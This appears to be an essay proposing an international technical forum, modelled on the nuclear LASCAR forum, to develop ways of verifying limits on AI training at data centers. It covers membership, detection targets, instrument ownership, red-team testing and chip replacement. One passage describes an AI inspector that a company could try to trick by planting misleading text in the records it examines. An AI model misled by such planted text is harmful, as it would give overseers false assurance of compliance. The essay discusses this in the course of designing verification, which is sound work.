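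A limit of 10^26 operations would already miss some of the most advanced models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that outsiders' estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, which suggests inspectors could not rely on such estimates. Kaplan still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so inspectors would have good reason to keep measuring it.

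Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved. But if the limit fell sixfold each year, the permitted gap would have to shrink sixfold too, or inspectors would become less and less able to rule out a violation. More small sites would also start to matter. A ban on all training would avoid the need to choose a number, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller training runs.

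Limits on training also miss improvements that come from using more computing after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a growing share of AI capability comes from this stage, for example when a model spends longer on a problem or works as an agent. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that 15 already had some basis in commercial products, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself.

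## Organizing a similar forum for AI data centers

No organization is responsible for getting AI verification equipment ready for use, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Its 2026 report on the automation of AI research cites some optimistic counts of barely 50 people working on the technology worldwide. The IAEA had a similar gap in 1987, when it knew of no method for inspecting a plant the size of Rokkasho, and LASCAR helped fill it. A forum on AI data centers could do similar work, but its members would trust each other far less than LASCAR's did.

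### Proposals and diplomacy in 2026

Support for verified limits spread in 2026 from researchers to the people who run AI companies. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China lead a group of countries in setting verified limits on the size of training runs. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

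Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in September. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, lists the international agreements he suggested from easiest to hardest, ranging from a ban on plainly malicious uses such as bioweapons, through testing before release and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, to a full pause. Amodei said he supported a pause but thought it unlikely. Eleven days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for common standards on testing and human oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman wanted countries to be able to compare evidence and verify compliance.

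Governments have agreed on much less. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also meant to share testing methods through the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after the summit, the two countries had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

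Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their speeches, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary says the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. In that account, he mentions no inspections or limits on training. The same week, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

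No intergovernmental technical forum on verifying the use of computing appears to exist. The closest equivalent is a network of government AI institutes founded in 2024, which works on evaluating models, not on inspecting data centers. Its ten members include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). Some Chinese and Western researchers have started working on verification themselves. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) use past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and could not verify together.

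### Starting before there is a treaty

The best argument for technical talks now is that instruments take longer to develop than governments may take to change their minds. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11 each led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, in the first case between rivals. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments might want an agreement within months. IFP expects that, with present tools, they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centers down. Developing safeguards can take much longer, as it did for Rokkasho, where the IAEA began work in 1987 and the safeguards came into use in 2006.

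One objection is that talks could become a substitute for agreement, with governments sending engineers to meetings for years while their companies kept building. LASCAR ran less risk of this because Japan had a plant on the way and a safeguards agreement in force, so someone was certain to use the forum's advice. An AI forum would have no guaranteed user for its advice.

The objection is partly right, because some disputes about verification are not technical. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI forum could not settle a dispute like that, but it could tell both governments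 what three inspections would probably detect and what seven would. A fixed end date would also make it harder for them to use the talks as an excuse.

Nobody has published a complete plan for such a forum. The order of steps below is inferred from LASCAR's history, although several authors have proposed parts of it.

### Choosing members and a sponsor

The comparison with LASCAR is weakest on membership. The five states in LASCAR were allies, and Japan already had a duty to accept inspectors. The United States and China are rivals, and no treaty between them creates such a duty. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its AI lead would have little reason to warn its rival about what it is doing. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks even that could be fragile, so the United States also has some reason to want warning of what China is doing.

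In 1988, the year LASCAR first met, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites it as a model for AI. The experiment shows that rivals can cooperate on technical work before they trust each other. However, the two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of their tests and were trying to bring it into force, while the AI talks would start without an agreed limit.

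LASCAR invited states that had large plants, planned them or studied how to inspect them. By the same rule, an AI forum would need the United States, China, and a few countries that host big data centers or make chips. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers both use a lot of computing in third countries, so a forum of only those two countries would leave out part of the problem. Such a data center may be in one country, in a building owned by a company from a second, with chips rented by a developer from a third, whereas the Rokkasho plant was in Japan and had a Japanese operator.

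There is also a case for including a country with no leading AI developer. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary from September 2026, argues that such a country has no companies to favor and no advanced AI program that could benefit from stolen secrets. It recommends Australia for the work but concedes that Beijing would probably not see an American ally as neutral. Permanent working-group chairmen, which LASCAR had, would be a problem for the same reason. Britain could chair LASCAR's group on chemical separation for years without objection, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other chair a group on network taps, so each group could have two chairs.

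The forum would need to include the companies, because they know how their data centers run from hour to hour. It should also admit a few independent researchers, whom LASCAR left out. These researchers could say publicly whether the other members had passed over a better method.

Finding a sponsor is harder. Japan paid for most of LASCAR because it needed inspection to work before it could comfortably open its plant. No government now needs verification to open a data center. Some AI companies say they want verification, but their money would bring back the worry about capture. Critics such as McKay already suspect that executives' warnings are partly marketing.

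IFP would start with an American consortium of companies, philanthropists and government, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US agency. IFP acknowledges that the US government's involvement might make other governments trust the equipment less, but thinks speed probably matters more. This approach is sensible for a national research program but would suit the forum poorly, because China would be asked to accept instruments that its rival had paid for and designed. Japan, by contrast, had helped design its own inspections.

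The United States and China would do better to split the cost of the meetings and secretariat equally, with each funding its own laboratories. The meetings need not cost much, judging by how little Britain spent on LASCAR. The forum would also have to create its own secretariat, since AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Daley imagines a jointly governed technical secretariat that would check records under a future agreement, and a small version could start by serving the forum.

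### Advice or commitment

LASCAR only gave advice, and an AI forum would probably have to begin the same way. A president who rejects global regulation of AI might still let engineers compare power meters. In an advisory forum, a government can also explore a method without promising to accept it at home.

But an advisory forum cannot give inspectors access to a site. Inspectors in Japan already had a right of entry before LASCAR began. At centrifuge plants, access was the point in dispute, and six governments had to make commitments. At AI data centers, the instruments are untested and inspectors also have no right to install them. One compromise would be an advisory forum in which each government makes one firm commitment, to provide a trial site and let experts from the other members work there.

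Early advice could also lock in a bad design. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of stations to monitor a nuclear test ban. Within months, new American data suggested that the network would miss more underground explosions than the experts had thought. The Soviet side did not want to reopen the question, and the two sides ended up arguing about the experts' report too.

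LASCAR avoided this by endorsing a range of techniques and leaving the choice to the IAEA. An AI forum could go a little further and publish performance requirements, such as the smallest training run that a site's monitoring must detect, without naming a device. It should also issue each requirement with a set date for revising it, so that a government asking for changes would not seem to be breaking a commitment.

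### Naming what inspectors must detect

LASCAR took its target from the IAEA, which was to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within about a month. An AI forum would have to choose its own target, and equipment makers are already waiting for one. Amodo writes that they need companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. A claim might be that a site does only inference, that it runs a model which has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data.

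Daley's example would make a good first target. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it, but neither would have to stop. This would give less protection than a cap but require less of both countries, and inspectors would learn to recognize a large training run, a skill they would also need under a cap. Baker and colleagues caution that, for any such rule, inspectors may be able to prove that a company complied without anyone knowing whether the rule makes AI safer.

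The target also needs a deadline. Suppose inspectors have to detect an undeclared run of 10^25 operations. Under the assumptions used earlier, a site with 100,000 chips could finish that run in about 28 hours using all of them, or in about 116 days using 1 percent. A one-month deadline would be too long in the first case, because the operator could have copied the finished model elsewhere weeks earlier. But a run that takes over a whole site should be easy to notice, just as a sudden loss of plutonium is easier to notice than a slow one. The forum could therefore set a deadline of hours for large diversions of computing and a month for small ones.

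The size of the run that matters is likely to shrink as algorithms improve. LASCAR met for 43 months, during which the amount of plutonium in a bomb stayed the same. If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall about 600-fold over the same period. IFP thinks the rate may be at least tenfold a year, in which case it would fall nearly 4,000-fold. A forum would do better to spend its first year working out how much monitoring each of several limits would require than negotiating a single limit. Governments could then choose among the limits when they are ready.

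### Writing requirements before designs are fixed

LASCAR came too late to change Rokkasho's basic design, and a forum for data centers would have even less time. xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, though it started with an existing factory building. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that companies can build a site using a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, in two years or less. If a forum took as long as LASCAR, sites planned after its first meeting would be built and filled with chips before its last.

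A forum for AI data centers could work faster if it did not try to be complete. A short list of things to leave room for, issued within six months, would be more useful to a designer than a thorough report after four years. The list would not need to specify which sensors inspectors will use, because an empty conduit can carry almost any cable.

Many large sites are already running, however, so the forum would have to write for two kinds of site.

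| What inspectors need | Site still being designed | Running site |
|---|---|---|
| A path for their cables | The designer adds spare conduits | Technicians find space in crowded cable trays, or inspectors authenticate data sent over the operator's network |
| Sealed cabinets | The plans set aside floor space near the power and network rooms | The operator gives up space it is using |
| A room of their own | It can have a separate entrance and power supply | Inspectors may get a converted office |
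| Splitters on network links | Installers fit them before the links carry traffic | The operator interrupts each link |
| A check for hidden connections | Inspectors look before workers close the walls and floors | Inspectors search finished rooms and may miss buried cables |

The Lowy Institute's commentary makes a similar point about new facilities and suggests that the Australian government support voluntary pilots in them. Australia has 160 data centers and 90 more in development.

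Retrofitting should still be easier than it was at Tokai. Data centers have no radiation, so a technician can walk up to a running rack and clamp a sensor around its power cable. The main cost may be downtime. If a site has 1,400 racks that cost $3 million each (IFP gives over $3 million for rack-sized systems) and last five years, the racks lose about $2.3 million in value per day. A two-week shutdown to install equipment would therefore waste about $32 million, less than 1 percent of the racks' price. Lost sales could exceed that, but the operator could also do the work a few racks at a time.

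These figures are assumptions and leave out the cost of the equipment, but they suggest that price would not be the main obstacle to a retrofit. An operator has a stronger reason to object, which is that strangers would be handling the network cables at a site that holds its most valuable models.

At a site already in operation, inspectors would also have no way to check what the chips did before inspections began. They would have to count the machines, start their records on an agreed day, and treat earlier work as unknown. The IAEA was in a similar position at West Valley.

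### Deciding who owns each instrument

LASCAR accepted shared instruments largely because space was short. That reason mostly doesn't apply to a data center, where a second power sensor takes up little room. Ehinger and Johnson argued for separate instruments after Rokkasho, and the case is even stronger when the states involved are rivals, because the host state and the operator may be working together against the inspectors, and the inspectors may be working for a foreign intelligence service.

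Inspectors should own the instruments at the few points where a false reading could hide a large violation, such as the main power supply and the links that leave the building. Elsewhere they could use the operator's readings, if the designers plan for authentication from the start. The instruments on Rokkasho's tanks ended up divided in roughly this way.

Ownership also affects secrecy. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access inspectors need to confirm compliance also exposes weaknesses. He thinks AI will make this worse, since better analysis of the same data would reveal both violations and secrets. A power recording that seems harmless when inspectors make it could reveal a model's design a few years later.

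This is a serious objection to the forum as well as to inspections, because the participants would be discussing how sites work and where monitoring fails. LASCAR's members kept their discussions confidential, but they were worried about commercial competitors, not hostile governments. An AI forum could reduce the risk by working on openly available models and older chips. Much of the published testing uses the H200, which according to AsiaOne is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under license. Laboratories in both countries could test it without revealing much. But China has ordered few H200s because it wants to build its own chips, so the forum would have to test those too.

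The forum could require inspectors to take the least detailed reading that meets the detection goal, and to delete raw recordings once they have compared them with the declaration. IFP describes a more ambitious option, an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would examine a company's secret records, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. But the company could try to trick it with misleading text in the records, and IFP expects new tricks and new defenses to keep emerging in response to each other.

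### Testing equipment against every party's suspicions

At Rokkasho, the main questions were whether the equipment worked and whether the operator could fool it. When the parties are rivals, each has its own suspicions, and a device has to address all of them.

| Party | What it suspects | A test that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | The operator can feed the device false readings | A team tries to hide training from it |
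| Operator | The device leaks trade secrets or disrupts work | A team tries to extract a model's design from its output |
| Host state | A foreign supplier has built in a way to spy | Experts take randomly chosen devices apart |
| Other states | The host and the operator have altered it together | Inspectors bring a replacement and compare the readings |

Random choice is useful because the supplier cannot predict which devices the experts will open. Suppose one country supplies 20 sensors and has tampered with half of them. If the other country picks five at random and takes them apart, it has a more than 98 percent chance of finding at least one altered sensor, assuming its experts can recognize tampering. If the supplier altered only one sensor, this check would have a 75 percent chance of missing it, so the other country would need to open more sensors or keep testing after installation.

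Some of this work has begun. Amodo reports that the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed with a government-funded team of attackers, who decide what to test and publish the results, including the failures. IFP proposes a larger contest in which teams would each run a small cluster of chips under a mock agreement. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it.

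An AI forum would have an advantage over LASCAR because teams could test its safeguards by trying to evade them. A team can hide a training run in a test cluster without endangering anyone, and do it again the next day. If inspectors caught 29 hidden runs in a row, they could say with 95 percent confidence that they would catch at least 90 percent of runs of that kind. Nobody could let a team steal 8 kg of plutonium from a working plant to test the inspectors, which is one reason the value of monitoring at Rokkasho is still a matter of judgment.

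The result would hold only for the tricks the team had tried. IFP warns that no contest would match what a leading intelligence service could do against a real agreement. A government that knew a way around the sensors would also have good reason to hide it during the tests. The measured rate would therefore be an upper limit on how well the monitoring would do against that government, and the forum should present it that way.

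### Building a full trial site

Tokai gave safeguards researchers a working plant for their experiments, but it was much smaller than Rokkasho, and several of Rokkasho's problems appeared only when its own equipment was in place. IFP similarly argues that testbeds and prizes for AI can produce good components but do not show that the components work together in a data center at an acceptable cost. IFP wants a pilot data center in which inspectors could verify everything, and expects this to take several attempts.

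IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. That is far more than LASCAR's meetings cost but far less than the cost of a large data center. The work could grow in stages, from the single racks that Amodo and Lucid are using now to one hall of a commercial site with a few thousand chips. The trial should last for months and include breakdowns, repairs and changes of customer, because that is when an honest operator is most likely to look suspicious.

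Two trial sites, one in the United States and one in China, would be better than one. Each government would then experience both inspecting and being inspected, and neither could dismiss the results as working only in the other's buildings. If that proved impossible, a third country could host the trial, though this would be a weaker test because neither the United States nor China would be risking its own secrets.

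The trial should also record what everything cost, since Rokkasho's published history gives very few such figures.

### Planning for new chips

LASCAR disbanded after delivering its report. The Rokkasho plant could operate without it because the plant's tanks and pipes were meant to last for decades. But if companies replace their AI chips about every five years, about a fifth of a typical site's equipment changes each year.

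Regular hardware replacement would make safeguards easier to phase in. An agreement could let existing racks run as they are and apply the full requirements only to new ones. With a steady five-year replacement cycle, coverage would reach about half the site after two and a half years and all of it after five, without a special shutdown. But an operator that wanted to avoid monitoring could keep its old chips running longer, so the agreement would need a deadline for full coverage.

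New chips would also make the inspectors' earlier measurements out of date. Kimpson's power monitor, for example, would need new recordings of permitted work for each new type of chip. The simplest rule would bar a new type of chip from service at a covered site until inspectors had witnessed those recordings. Companies would accept this only if the process took days rather than months, since they could lose their place in the market if they were late to use new chips.

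Chip designers need warning even earlier than builders do. Baker and colleagues list security features that could let future chips report on their own work, and they identify getting these features into leading chips as an open challenge. Designers settle such features well before a chip goes on sale, so the forum would have to send them its requirements while data centers were still installing the previous generation. It would also have to keep meeting for as long as the chips kept changing.
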